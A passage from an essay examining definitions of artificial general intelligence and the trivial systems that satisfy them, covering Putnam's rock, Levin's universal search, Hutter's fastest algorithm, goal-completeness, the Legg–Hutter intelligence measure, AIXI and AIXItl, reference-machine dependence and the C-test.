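Chalmers replies that Putnam has matched only one run of the automaton. To implement it, the rock would have to follow all of the automaton's rules, including those that were not used during those seven minutes. However the rock came to be in a state corresponding to A, it would have to move next to one corresponding to B. Putnam's construction does not guarantee that *b* would still have followed *a* if a truck had shaken the rock at 12:03. And if the automaton has two further states, C and D, that never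 came up, Putnam has not matched them with anything in the rock. Chalmers points out that a videotape of his life could go through the same sequence of states as he did without being a cognitive system.

Chalmers then shows that this reply is not enough. Suppose the rock contains a clock and a dial. A clock here is any part that reliably goes through a sequence of states, and a dial is any part that stays in whatever position someone sets it to. With suitable labels, such a rock follows all the rules of any automaton that takes no inputs. He concludes that these automata are too simple to describe a mind.

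If the automaton has inputs and outputs, an ordinary rock no longer qualifies as implementing it, but odd cases remain. Suppose one device always outputs 0, and another tests whether its input is prime and then outputs 0 either way. If the first device also has a dial and records its inputs, it meets the conditions for implementing the second, although it never tests whether an input is prime.

To exclude this case, Chalmers requires the states to have parts, like the squares of a Turing machine's tape, and each part to correspond to a separate region of the physical system. A trivial system can still meet this definition if every region keeps a complete record of all the regions at each step. With three regions, the record triples in length at each step, so after 100 steps it is about 5 × 10<sup>47</sup> times its original length. Chalmers thought it likely that no physically possible system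 could do this, but he was still troubled that such systems were logically possible and would meet his definition.

The problem has since returned for neural networks. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that, under minimal conditions, every neural network implements every algorithm if there are no limits on how its states may be matched with the algorithm's. Some limits are therefore needed, and philosophers still disagree about which ones. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop defends the weaker claim that every open system matches a single run of an automaton over a limited time. That claim may matter for his topic, whether running a program could produce conscious experience, but it matters less for ability, because whether a machine can add also depends on what it would do with numbers not used in that run.

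The digits of π cannot respond to other numbers. If someone wants to use them to add 23 and 34, the answer, 57, first appears at the 404th and 405th decimal places, but that person can recognize it only after doing the sum. The position, 404, also has more digits than the answer. If the digits of π behave as if random, an answer of *n* digits will typically first appear about 10<sup>*n*</sup> places along, so writing down its position takes about as many digits as writing down the answer.

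A commenter on *Turing-Complete vs Turing-Universal* suggested that the method of translation should not itself be Turing-complete. This rule is too weak, because a method that is far from Turing-complete can still do sums. A better rule is to fix the method of reading before anyone asks a question. For example, someone might decide to look for the sum of 23 and 34 at decimal place 2,334, the sum of 41 and 12 at place 4,112, and so on, and would be right about one time in a hundred.

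Some authors base the answer on whether people can control the object. *A Behavioural Foundation for Natural Computing and a Programmability Test* (2013) proposes to test whether one can make a system behave in different ways. An engineer might build a computer from a rock's particles, but she can't program the rock as it is. *Autonomous Physical Computation* (2026) likewise requires physical means of putting information in and getting it out. A thrown rock has no such means, so it does not compute its path. Billiard balls can compute if someone arranges their collisions to carry out logical operations.

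These tests distinguish a laptop from a rock, but they don't weaken the original objection, since a blank laptop is about as programmable as anything can be. Chalmers's account is more useful. A blank laptop does not implement a chess program, because it has no states that would change in the right way if someone made a move. It implements the program only after someone installs it.

### Bennett's alternative

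Bennett considers it a mistake to judge software on its own. A chess program is only a file until hardware runs it, and the same file may play brilliantly on one processor and fail to start on another. He writes the program's success as *f*<sub>3</sub>(*f*<sub>2</sub>(*f*<sub>1</sub>)), where *f*<sub>1</sub> is the software, *f*<sub>2</sub> is the hardware that turns it into behavior, and *f*<sub>3</sub> is the environment that determines whether the behavior succeeds. The environment includes the people who judge the result, so a program that plays brilliantly may still disappoint a father who wanted an opponent his six-year-old could beat.

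In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, Bennett (2023) thinks that AI researchers have repeated René Descartes's division of mind from body, with software as the mind. He calls this mistake computational dualism. The objection matters little for everyday software, which gives the same results on most suitable computers. It matters more for definitions that score abstract programs, because the choice of an imaginary interpreter can change which program scores best.

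Bennett addresses this problem by treating software, hardware and environment as one system and comparing whole systems by the tasks they complete. If system A completes every task that system B completes and more, A is more adaptable than B. He intends this comparison to cover how quickly a system adapts and how much energy it uses. He reserves "AGI" for a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist, which means it can plan useful experiments and learn about cause and effect.

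This excludes the blank laptop, which completes no tasks. But the comparison leaves most pairs of systems unranked. If multiplying two twelve-digit numbers within a second counts as a task, a pocket calculator can complete a task that an ordinary scientist can't, so the scientist doesn't count as more adaptable than the calculator. The comparison also favors the bundle of narrow programs. A box with a chess engine and a translator completes more tasks than the same box without the translator, so it counts as more adaptable, although neither program has learned anything. Bennett can exclude the box only through his further requirement that an AGI work like a scientist. Scientists meet that requirement, but it is less clear how many other people do.

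Bennett's approach also depends on the boundary between the system and its surroundings. If the programmer is part of the laptop's environment, the laptop will complete new tasks whenever she programs it to do them. Bennett would have to say which of those tasks count as the laptop's own.

### The cases that survive

A definition can exclude the blank computer by asking what a system can do now or could learn without help, as long as the programmer does not count as part of the system. Harding and Sharadin's test also excludes agents that act at random or always do the same thing. It does not exclude a complete lookup table, because the table gives different answers to different questions and the same answer when a question is reworded. Harding and Sharadin accept a similar case, in which a man called Kevin judges whether vases date from the Ming dynasty. They say that if he had memorized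 every Ming vase, it would be fair to call him able to detect forgeries.

The bundle of narrow programs also passes, since it really can do each task on its list. A definition that requires learning without help, like the LessWrong commenter's, excludes the bundle and the table but not exhaustive program search.

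## Programs that solve every problem by trying all solutions

In 1973 the computer scientist Leonid Levin described an exhaustive program search simple enough to fit on a page. It solves any solvable problem whose solutions a machine can check, and in one technical sense no other method is faster. Its simplicity makes it a more troubling case for definitions of artificial general intelligence, because a definition that included elaborate software would at least include something impressive.

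### Sharing time among all programs

Suppose someone wants two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633. Finding them takes some work, but checking a proposed pair takes one multiplication. Levin's search is meant for problems of this kind. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes the general task as finding some *y* for which *g*(*y*) = *x*, given a value *x* and a function *g* that a machine can compute quickly. In this example, *g* multiplies two numbers, *x* is 8,633, and *y* is the pair 89 and 97.

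A search through all programs has to run many of them side by side. If it ran them one at a time, checking each output before starting the next, it would get stuck on the first program that never stops, and no general method can identify all such programs in advance. *Algorithmic Information Theory* introduces the idea with two algorithms. A machine that alternates between them, and stops when either one finds the answer, takes at most twice as long as the faster one, even if nobody knows beforehand which one is faster.

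There are infinitely many programs, so they cannot all have equal shares of the time. Levin's search gives a program of *l* bits a fraction 2<sup>−*l*</sup> of the total, so shorter programs get more. It uses a code in which no program is the beginning of another, so the shares never add up to more than the whole. If the only programs were 0, 10, 110 and 111, for example, the first would get half the time, the second a quarter, and the other two an eighth each.

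The machine can do this in phases. In phase *i*, it runs every program of up to *i* bits from the beginning, giving a program of *l* bits 2<sup>*i*−*l*</sup> steps. In phase 3 of the small example, program 0 gets four steps, 10 gets two, and 110 and 111 get one each. In phase 4, these allowances double. Whenever a program stops, the machine checks its output, because a program could print anything. The search ends when an output passes.

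Suppose that some program of *l* bits finds and checks a solution in *t* steps. Since it gets one step in every 2<sup>*l*</sup>, the whole search takes at most about 2<sup>*l*</sup> × *t* steps. Restarting the programs in each phase can make this up to four times larger. The search may end sooner if another program finds a solution first. In the worst case, the successful program contains the answer and just prints it.

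### From thirteen days to forty billion years

The factor 2<sup>*l*</sup> grows very quickly. Consider a machine that performs 10<sup>18</sup> steps a second, roughly the speed of a leading supercomputer, and a solving program that needs a million steps. Run on its own, that program would finish in a trillionth of a second. If the machine has to find it first, the limit depends on the program's length:

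| Length of the solving program | Longest time the search could take |
|---|---|
| 40 bits | About 1 second |
| 60 bits | About 13 days |
| 80 bits | About 38,000 years |
| 100 bits | About 40 billion years |

A hundred bits is about a dozen typed characters, and most useful programs are far longer. Forty billion years is about three times the age of the universe.

In theory, though, the search does very well, because the factor 2<sup>*l*</sup> depends on the solving program but not on the particular problem it is given. If a 100-bit program could factor any number, the search would take at most 2<sup>100</sup> times as long as that program, whether the number had ten digits or ten million. Computer scientists often ignore constant factors and compare algorithms by how their running times grow with the size of the problem. By that standard, Levin's search is as fast as the best program for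 the problem.

Hutter gives an example of how slow a search can be and still count as optimal up to a constant factor. A search cruder than Levin's numbers all the programs and runs them in the order 1213121412131215, and so on, so that program 1 gets every second step, program 2 every fourth, and program *k* one step in 2<sup>*k*</sup>. The thousandth program gets one step in about 10<sup>301</sup>. The cruder search is still optimal in this sense because Levin's search is one of the programs on the list.

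Requiring in a definition that a system learn "efficiently" would therefore not help if the word has only this technical meaning. Levin (2022), in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, stresses that optimal search ignores constant factors completely, and concludes that people must have some fairly efficient and fairly universal methods of guessing built in, though nobody knows what those methods are.

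### Hutter's fastest algorithm

Levin's search has to check each candidate, and its running time includes the factor 2<sup>*l*</sup> every time it solves a problem. Hutter designed an algorithm that avoids both. It starts from an exact specification of a problem, which can be a slow program that solves it, and looks for a faster program that provably gives the same answers.

Three processes run at the same time. The first gets a tenth of the machine's time and goes through every proof in a formal system of logic. Whenever a proof shows that some program *p* always agrees with the specification and never exceeds a stated time limit, the process adds *p* and its limit to a list. The second process gets another tenth and calculates each listed limit for the input *x*. The third gets the remaining eight tenths. It runs whichever listed program has the lowest limit so far, first for one step,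 then for two, four, eight and so on, until a program finishes. The answer doesn't need to be checked, because the program has already been proved correct.

Hutter proved that the total time is at most

5 · *t*<sub>*p*</sub>(*x*) + *d*<sub>*p*</sub> · *s*<sub>*p*</sub>(*x*) + *c*<sub>*p*</sub>

for every program *p* that has such a proof. Here *t*<sub>*p*</sub>(*x*) is the program's time limit on input *x*, and *s*<sub>*p*</sub>(*x*) is the time it takes to calculate that limit, which is often very short. The numbers *d*<sub>*p*</sub> and *c*<sub>*p*</sub> do not depend on *x*. For large enough inputs, the first term usually dominates, so the algorithm takes at most about five times as long as the fastest program whose correctness and speed anyone could prove.

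Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices shows how strong this result is. The method taught in school takes about 2*n*<sup>3</sup> steps. Hutter did not know whether any method took only about *n*<sup>2</sup> log *n* steps. If one exists, along with the necessary proof, his algorithm already multiplies very large matrices in at most about five times that method's time, even though no mathematician has discovered the method.

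The two constants make the algorithm impractical, and Hutter calls his estimates of them "tremendous." The first, *d*<sub>*p*</sub>, is 40 times 2 raised to the combined length in bits of the program and its time limit. The second, *c*<sub>*p*</sub>, covers the search for the proof and doubles with each additional bit of the proof's length. For a proof of 1,000 bits, *c*<sub>*p*</sub> would exceed 10<sup>300</sup> steps, and 1,000 bits is only about two lines of text, far too short for most proofs about real programs. The algorithm can keep its list for later inputs, so it has to find the proof only once, but even one such search is infeasible.

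The algorithm is short. It consists of the problem's specification and a fixed number of other instructions, which are the same for every problem and contain nothing about multiplication or any other subject.

### A laptop that eventually learns anything

An otherwise blank laptop with Levin's search installed meets the standard of the LessWrong commenter who counted OpenCog as an AGI, even though it has none of OpenCog's refinements. The installer needs no knowledge of factoring, chess or Portuguese. In an afternoon, a programmer could therefore make any computer meet a definition that requires only eventual success on problems with checkable solutions.

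A defender of the definition could point to the problems that the search can't handle. Many of these, such as judging whether a novel is good or whether a country should join a currency union, have no test that a machine could apply. Hutter says that reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards while acting in an environment, does not fit Levin's scheme either. He designed a separate agent for that purpose, AIXItl, with a similarly enormous running time. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015) adapts the search to tasks that involve chance, where one good result may be luck. But the search also has to be able to try again after a failure. It could not find a driving program by testing candidates on a real road, because an early failure could wreck the car.

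These limits on the search are real, but they do little to fix a definition that allows unlimited time. People make decisions about novels and currencies using what they learned elsewhere, and they learn to drive in a few dozen hours with few crashes. Requiring a machine to do the same means requiring it to succeed in few attempts and with little evidence. That requirement is much better than eventual success, and it would exclude the laptop, but it is no longer about what a machine could do in principle.

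Another complaint is that the laptop solves problems without learning anything. If it spends thirteen days on one problem and then gets a similar one, it starts from scratch and may need another thirteen. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, describe what learning would add. They follow an observation by Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of the mathematical theory of prediction, that experience makes useful programs shorter to describe, since a new program can reuse parts of old ones. Every bit saved halves the search time. They express this as

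log speed-up = *I*(*h* : *D*)

where *h* is the solution, *D* is the past data, and *I*(*h* : *D*) is the number of bits that the two have in common. The logarithm is to base 2. If past data supplied 40 of the 100 bits in the last row of the table, the limit would fall from 40 billion years to 13 days.

A machine with unlimited time does not need to learn. Achille and Soatto note that it could prove any provable theorem by going through all possible proofs, without having studied any mathematics. They warn that AI models with enough computing power and a reward signal could become "savants", which find solutions by brute force and gain no insight, and they argue for measuring success per unit of time or computation. Their results cover only tasks with a known test, and they acknowledge that most real problems also involve working out from data what counts as success. For tasks with a known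 test, they give a good reason not to define general intelligence as the ability to succeed eventually, because a system that has learned nothing can do that too.

### How soon an agent has to succeed

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) reviews definitions by psychologists, some of whom define intelligence as a capacity to acquire new abilities. Legg and Hutter ask whether an agent must handle a task immediately, after a short period of learning, or only eventually. They say that immediate success at a difficult task is a matter of experience, and that success in the very long run might take little intelligence, because trying a vast number of solutions might eventually work. They conclude that intelligence seems to be the ability to learn and adapt as quickly as the problem allows.

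Whether this fully answers the laptop example depends on what "quickly" measures. A robot at a door with a four-digit lock may need 10,000 attempts if it tries the codes one after another, and anyone watching will see that it learns slowly. But if the robot has read the lock's wiring diagram and can test all 10,000 codes in its memory before it touches the door, it will open the lock on the first attempt, using the same exhaustive method.

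Legg and Hutter count how much an agent has to interact with its environment, not how much it computes between interactions. They describe limits on computing resources, as part of a definition of intelligence, as "either superfluous, or wrong". Their remark therefore counts against machines that try vast numbers of solutions in the environment, but not against those that try them internally. Levin's search can do most of its work internally, since it applies only where solutions can be checked quickly.

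### Goal-completeness and its degenerate case

In *Goal-Completeness is like Turing-Completeness for AGI*, a LessWrong post from December 2023, the entrepreneur Liron Shapira defines generality as goal-completeness. He calls an AI goal-complete if it can take any goal as input and choose actions that effectively steer the future toward it. He compares such an AI to Turing's universal machine, because it could pursue any other AI's goal just as a universal machine can simulate any other Turing machine.

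Shapira uses the analogy to predict that one general AI system for pursuing goals will replace many narrow ones. In the 1970s, a video game such as Breakout had its own special circuits. Engineers later found it easier to put a general-purpose chip in nearly everything and change the software, so an electric toothbrush now has much the same basic design as the computer that guided Apollo to the moon.

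The first of two objections from a commenter called Razied comes from the no-free-lunch theorem, which implies that no method of searching for the best option beats blind guessing on average if every possible way of scoring the options is equally likely. Razied argued that most possible goals are gibberish that specifies a position for every atom in the universe, and that random action does as well as a superintelligence when averaged over all possible goals. Other commenters replied that people's actual goals are nothing like a random sample. This seems right, but it requires changing "any goal" to "any goal of the kind people might care about".

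Razied's second objection is closer to the trivial cases. An AI that acts at random until it reaches a state that satisfies its goal will eventually achieve any goal, provided that none of its actions makes the goal unreachable. Razied concluded that the word "effectively" contained everything interesting in the definition, and that accepting arbitrary goals added very little.

Shapira conceded that an AI that steers very slowly or weakly, for example by trying every possible action in turn, is a degenerate case of the concept. He thought Turing's concept had the same problem, and asked whether a machine that lists every possible output would count as a universal machine. It would not, because a universal machine has to produce the output of the particular program it is given, and listing all outputs doesn't identify that one. Turing's definition excludes this case without a word like "effectively",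 but it includes slow machines. Rule 110, the cellular automaton that Cook proved universal, is impractical but still fully universal. If goal-completeness worked the same way, the AI that tries every action in turn would be fully goal-complete.

Shapira's main defense is that the term picks out a real group of systems. He sees a large cluster of agents that can pursue almost any goal with reasonable power, including humans, natural selection and, probably within a few years, AI. Other animals and narrow AI form a second cluster. A program that tries every action in turn belongs to neither cluster, and it makes no practical difference because nobody will reach a goal like landing on the moon that way.

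People use many words this way. They can tell chairs from tables without a definition, even if the occasional piece of furniture is hard to classify. Shapira may well be right that humans differ from other animals in roughly the way he describes. But to group a new system with humans rather than with chess engines, we need to know which similarities matter and how much of each is enough. When other readers pressed him, Shapira gave some criteria. He wrote that humans can represent any goal in a large domain such as the physical universe, and in a large fraction of cases can think of ways to advance it to an appreciable degree. The cluster itself excludes nothing, but these criteria are at least the beginning of a definition, and they exclude the AI that tries every action because they require a certain level of performance.

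The proposed members also fit the definition poorly. Natural selection does not work toward arbitrary goals. Left to itself, it favors whatever reproduces best, which it finds by trying enormous numbers of variants over millions of years. Unlike blind search, it keeps partial successes and builds on them, but it is an odd member of a group meant to exclude slow trial and error. Shapira explained that humans are general intelligences in the sense that many people "in the smartest quartile" can make plans that do much better than chance on a very broad range of goals, which, taken literally, leaves open whether the other three quarters qualify.

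Systems that fall between the clusters are the biggest problem, because those are the ones people argue about. Shapira wrote that GPT-4 could pursue goals across a larger domain than any earlier system, since it gave satisfying answers to a large fraction of requests, but he did not count it as goal-complete. If someone thinks GPT-4 is already close enough to humans, a cluster with no stated boundary gives them no reason to draw the line elsewhere.

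## The Legg–Hutter measure of performance over all computable environments

Legg and Hutter give every agent a score rather than dividing machines into intelligent and unintelligent ones. The score is meant to capture their informal definition of intelligence, an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and their formula defines each part of this phrase mathematically.

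### From the phrase to the formula

In each cycle, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a game in which a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads up (the action), sees how they land (the observation), and wins a dollar if she is right (the reward). A tester can't assume that an arbitrary machine understands instructions, so she has to convey the goal through rewards, as a trainer does with a dog. Almost any goal fits this scheme because the reward can depend on any outcome, such as winning a game or solving a puzzle.

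An agent's success in an environment is its expected total reward. Researchers usually keep this total finite by giving later rewards less weight, which requires deciding how far ahead an intelligent agent should look. Legg and Hutter avoid this decision by including only environments where the total reward never exceeds 1.

They take "a wide range of environments" to mean every environment that a computer could simulate, including those that involve chance, as long as a computer can work out the probabilities. There are infinitely many of these, so they cannot all have equal weight. The formula gives more weight to simpler environments. It measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object on a chosen universal computer, called the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print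 it, while a typical random string of that length has no description much shorter than itself. Each additional bit of complexity halves an environment's weight:

Υ(*π*) = ∑<sub>*μ* ∈ *E*</sub> 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup> · *V*(*π*, *μ*)

Here *π* is the agent and Υ (upsilon) is its score. *E* is the set of all environments, *μ* is one of them, and *K*(*μ*) is its Kolmogorov complexity. *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the agent's expected total reward in *μ*. An environment with a complexity of 5 bits has a weight of 1/32, and one with a complexity of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024.

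Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. If an intelligence test asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. The polynomial 2*k*<sup>4</sup> − 20*k*<sup>3</sup> + 70*k*<sup>2</sup> − 98*k* + 48 also produces those four numbers, but then gives 58, which nobody would call the intelligent answer. On average, the weights reward agents for preferring simple explanations.

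*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the breadth of the measure but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. Even if it is wise to prefer the simpler explanation of some data, it doesn't seem to follow that success in simple environments matters more than success in complex ones. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) notes that the measure also assumes all environments can be compared on a single scale. If one robot is good at navigation and another at conversation, the weights alone determine which is more intelligent.

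Still, some weighting is necessary, and an advantage of unequal weights is that the no-free-lunch theorem, which Razied used against goal-completeness, does not apply to this measure. The theorem applies only if all possibilities count equally.

### How simple agents rank

Legg and Hutter check the formula by reasoning about how a series of simple agents would score, without calculating the scores. An agent that acts at random scores lowest, apart from agents that are trying to fail. The chess computer Deep Blue also scores very low because it can only play chess, which is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many.

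A very basic learning program beats them both. It keeps a table of which rewards followed each action after each observation. Nine times out of ten it takes the action with the best record, and otherwise it acts at random. This exploits some regularity in many environments. But the program fails in an environment that gives a reward only when the agent switches between "up" and "down", because its table doesn't record the agent's previous action. A version that records the last two cycles succeeds there and ranks higher.

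Both versions fail in an environment modelled on a playground slide. Resting at the bottom gives a small reward in each cycle, while climbing gives none at first but leads to a much larger reward on the way down. A third version climbs because it adds up the next two rewards it expects before acting, and it ranks higher still.

To see how the formula produces such rankings, suppose there are only three environments, two simple ones and chess. One agent, the generalist, does well in the simple environments but plays chess badly. Another, the specialist, plays perfect chess but earns no reward elsewhere.

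| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Generalist's reward | Specialist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple environment A | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Simple environment B | 8 bits | 1/256 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Chess | 30 bits | About one in a billion | 0.05 | 1 |

The generalist scores 0.9/32 + 0.7/256, or about 0.031, and its chess score adds almost nothing. The specialist scores about 10<sup>−9</sup>. A real chess program, even one that only enforces the rules, is much longer than 30 bits, so the actual gap would be wider.

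A blank computer gives the same empty reply in every cycle, so it counts as a constant agent. Its score is low but not zero. In the game with two fair coins, for example, always guessing one head is the best strategy, because it wins half the time while random guessing wins a third of the time. But most environments that reward one constant action have a roughly equally simple counterpart that rewards a different one, so a constant agent gains little overall.

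The bundle of narrow programs also scores poorly, at least in its usual form. Adding a chess engine would raise its score by about a billionth in the example above. The bundle could do better by covering simple environments instead, but it isn't told which environment it is in, so the switch that picks the right program would have to work this out from observations and rewards. A bundle that managed this across millions of environments would be learning, and it would no longer be clear why it should count as just a bundle of narrow programs.

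### A ranking without a threshold

The formula does not specify how high a score an agent needs to count as generally intelligent. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter defends this by arguing that intelligence comes in degrees and any threshold would be arbitrary. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats the continuous scale as an advantage, because it lets people discuss AGI and superintelligence without defining either very precisely.

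The Legg–Hutter measure ranks the blank computer near the bottom and sets no threshold for general intelligence. The human score is the obvious threshold, but nobody knows what it is. Legg and Hutter suspect that it might not be very high compared with some machine-learning algorithms, because much of the brain is specialized for handling information from human senses. The weights make this more likely, because complex environments count for very little. A person's skill with tax law or broken dishwashers would add almost nothing to her score, and a program could outscore her on millions of very simple games that would bore her.

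Another possible threshold is chance performance. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, mention that one can choose the weights symmetrically, so that a random agent scores exactly one half. Any higher score would then be better than chance. But the table-learner would presumably score above one half, and few people would call it generally intelligent.

### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

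AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter designed before he and Legg published the measure, gets the highest possible score. Legg and Hutter derived the formula from AIXI's equations, so its top score follows by construction and is not independent evidence that the measure is right.

AIXI treats every program that could be generating its observations as a hypothesis, and gives shorter programs more weight. It drops programs that conflict with its observations. It then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward, taking into account how it would act later.

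Suppose an agent faces two buttons and considers only three hypotheses. A 3-bit program says that the left button always gives a reward and the right one never does. A 4-bit program says the reverse. A 6-bit program says that only the left button gives a reward, and only on even-numbered presses. The shortest program has the most weight, so the agent presses left. If it gets no reward, it drops that hypothesis. The other two have weights of 1/16 and 1/64, which are 80 and 20 percent of the remaining weight, so it presses right. AIXI does the same with all programs and looks ahead over its whole lifetime.

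No computer can run AIXI, because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) explains that a program could produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on AIXI's next action, but nobody could be sure that it had settled. Practical approximations have to consider far fewer hypotheses. Hutter reports that one of them learned tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and a version of Pac-Man by trial and error, without being given the rules.

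### AIXItl and the cost of each action

Hutter's AIXItl is a computable variant of AIXI. It considers only programs of up to *l* bits and runs each for at most *t* steps per cycle. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it would earn from then on. AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate.

A program could be selected every time by exaggerating its estimate of its expected reward. To prevent this, AIXItl first checks every possible proof up to a set length and keeps only the programs proven never to overestimate their expected reward. Hutter proved that the resulting agent can always justify an estimate at least as high as that of any program within the three limits.

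AIXItl's program is short because its length grows only with the logarithm of the limits. But each action takes about *t* · 2<sup>*l*</sup> steps. If programs are limited to 100 bits and a million steps each, the supercomputer that might need 40 billion years for one of Levin's searches would need about that long for every action. The search for proofs before the first action would take even longer.

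The theorem has limits. A program that acts well but cannot prove a good estimate of its reward loses to one that can. AIXItl may also switch programs in every cycle, so each program must be able to continue a strategy that another started. Hutter compares this with taking over someone else's chess game halfway through.

AIXItl, which searches exhaustively through programs, should come close to AIXI if its limits on time and program length are generous. The Legg–Hutter measure ignores how long an agent takes over each action, so this search can score near the top. Legg and Hutter would accept this result, since they reject resource limits as part of the definition.

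Hutter considers the separation of learning from computing one of his most important insights. His example is a message encrypted with a public key. The key determines the two prime numbers needed to decrypt the message, so AIXI needs very little additional information and could decipher it after very few attempts. A real computer might take longer than the age of the universe to find the primes. He also points out that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial but not driving a car, since even defining the driving problem exactly is hard.

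AIXItl is a less trivial case than the laptop that runs Levin's search, because it has to infer what its environment rewards from a limited number of observations. Like the robot that tests every code in its memory before it touches the door, it looks stupid only to someone who sees its calculations as well as its behavior. Whether the measure should exclude AIXItl depends on whether it matters that a method is stupid when its results are excellent.

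### When the reference machine changes

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the reference machine. One universal computer can simulate another if it first reads a translation program, so changing machines changes the complexity of any object by at most the length of that program. This difference is small for long strings. In the Legg–Hutter formula, however, each additional bit halves a weight, so a 26-bit translation program can change a weight by a factor of 67 million.

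Suppose the three environments in the table are measured on a new machine that has chess built in, with a code 2 bits long. Any other program needs a 26-bit prefix, after which the new machine behaves like the old one, so the two simple environments now have complexities of 31 and 34 bits. The specialist scores 1/4, and the generalist scores about 0.0125, nearly all of it from its poor chess. The specialist is now ahead by a factor of 20, although neither agent has changed.

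Legg and Hutter acknowledged that how agents rank can depend on the reference machine. They suggested requiring a simple one, and expected the choice among simple machines to make little difference for highly capable agents. Leike and Hutter showed how badly a poorly chosen machine can affect the ranking.

Leike and Hutter start with any computable way of behaving, such as doing nothing. They construct a reference machine that gives most of the weight to one environment with a threat in it. This environment behaves like a mixture of all the usual ones as long as the agent does nothing, but if the agent does anything else, the rewards stop forever. With these weights, AIXI does nothing unless it expects almost no reward from inactivity. While it does nothing, its observations fit the environment with the threat just as well as the usual mixture, so it never discovers whether the threat is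 real. They call these weights a dogmatic prior because AIXI behaves like a believer who is too afraid of hell to question a dogma.

With a suitable reference machine, doing nothing therefore scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. A blank computer that always sends an empty reply could rank just below AIXI.

The ranking can also be rigged against AIXI. Leike and Hutter take AIXI as defined on an ordinary machine and identify the first action it would take. They then give nearly all the weight to an environment in which that action ends all rewards, while any other first action brings the maximum reward forever. AIXI then scores close to 0, and any agent that starts with a different action scores close to 1.

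If the measure counts only a fixed number of cycles, there is a reference machine on which all agents get the same score. Each of its programs starts with a string of bits, one per cycle, that scrambles the agent's actions. All such strings have equal weight, so the agent's choices make no difference on average.

These machines are contrived, but nobody has found a rule that excludes them. Calculations by Leike and Hutter suggest that requiring a short translator between the chosen machine and an ordinary one would not help much. Suppose the dogmatic machine makes AIXI stick to doing nothing whenever it expects more than 1 percent of the maximum reward. Ordinary programs then need only 7 extra bits to run on the dogmatic machine. To simulate the dogmatic machine, an ordinary one mainly needs a description of the required behavior, and "do nothing" is very short. The requirement also leaves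 open which machine counts as ordinary. The physicist Markus Müller tried to find a natural choice by examining how easily universal machines simulate one another, but he proved that the average he was looking for doesn't exist.

Leike and Hutter proved that no agent does at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in at least one, so this kind of comparison cannot replace a choice of weights. Wherever two agents first act differently, some environment gives rewards forever after one action and none after the other. Whether a capable learner scores higher than an agent that does nothing therefore depends on the weights.

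*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that adding some exploration to AIXI can alleviate the problem. Exploration would help an agent escape a bad prior, because the agent would sometimes test the threat. It would not fix the measure, because doing nothing would still score close to the maximum on the dogmatic machine.

Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, although it may still serve as a gold standard. Their results prove that bad reference machines exist, but not that anyone would choose one by accident. On a plain reference machine, Legg and Hutter's ranking of simple agents still seems reasonable. But the formula excludes the blank computer only after someone has decided which reference machines are natural, much as the digits of π fail as a calculator only after someone has fixed how to read them.

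### Tests that count running time

Kolmogorov complexity treats a short program as simple even if it runs for a trillion years. Levin's alternative, Kt complexity, adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length:

*Kt*(*x*) = min<sub>*p*</sub> { length of *p* + log<sub>2</sub>(running time of *p*) }

The minimum is over all programs *p* that produce *x*. For example, a 40-bit program that runs for 2<sup>20</sup> steps has a total of 60, while a 45-bit program that runs for 2<sup>10</sup> steps has a total of 55 and so counts as simpler. The measure is closely related to Levin's search, which takes roughly 2<sup>*Kt*</sup> steps to find a solution.

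Legg and Hutter suggest replacing Kolmogorov complexity with Kt in a practical test, because Kt can be computed. This would fix the problem of uncomputable weights, but it would not exclude AIXItl, because Kt takes into account the running time of the environment's program and does not limit the agent's.

The C-test, which José Hernández-Orallo and a colleague published in 1998, uses Kt complexity to set the difficulty of letter puzzles like those in IQ tests. The series a, d, g, j, which continues with m, has a difficulty of 9. The series a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a difficulty of 12. The next letter is g, because the series alternates between a backward alphabet and a forward one that skips every other letter.

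Each puzzle must also have only one reasonable answer. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) gives a, b, b, c, c as an example that the test would exclude. The next letter is c if the *n*th letter of the alphabet appears *n* times, but d if every letter after the first appears twice, and neither rule is much simpler than the other. Legg and Hutter point out that this requirement also makes the test less sensitive to the reference machine, since a small change in complexity will not usually change the best answer.

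The C-test is computable and people can take it, but it is easier to cheat than the Legg–Hutter measure. The examinee only has to continue sequences, so a program written for letter puzzles could do very well and be useless at everything else. Exhaustive search would also pass, given enough time, because the original test determined the difficulty of its puzzles by enumerating programs.

In 2010 Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed an "anytime" test that uses interactive environments instead. It starts with simple environments and short sessions, then adjusts the difficulty to the agent's performance. The tester can stop at any time and get an estimate, which is more reliable the longer the test has run. The environments balance rewards against penalties so that a random agent scores zero on average. The test also measures success in real time, which excludes the slowest trivial cases,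 such as an exhaustive search that would use up its session before doing anything useful. But when researchers gave a simple version to people and to Q-learning, a basic algorithm that stores what it learns in a table, the two scored about the same.

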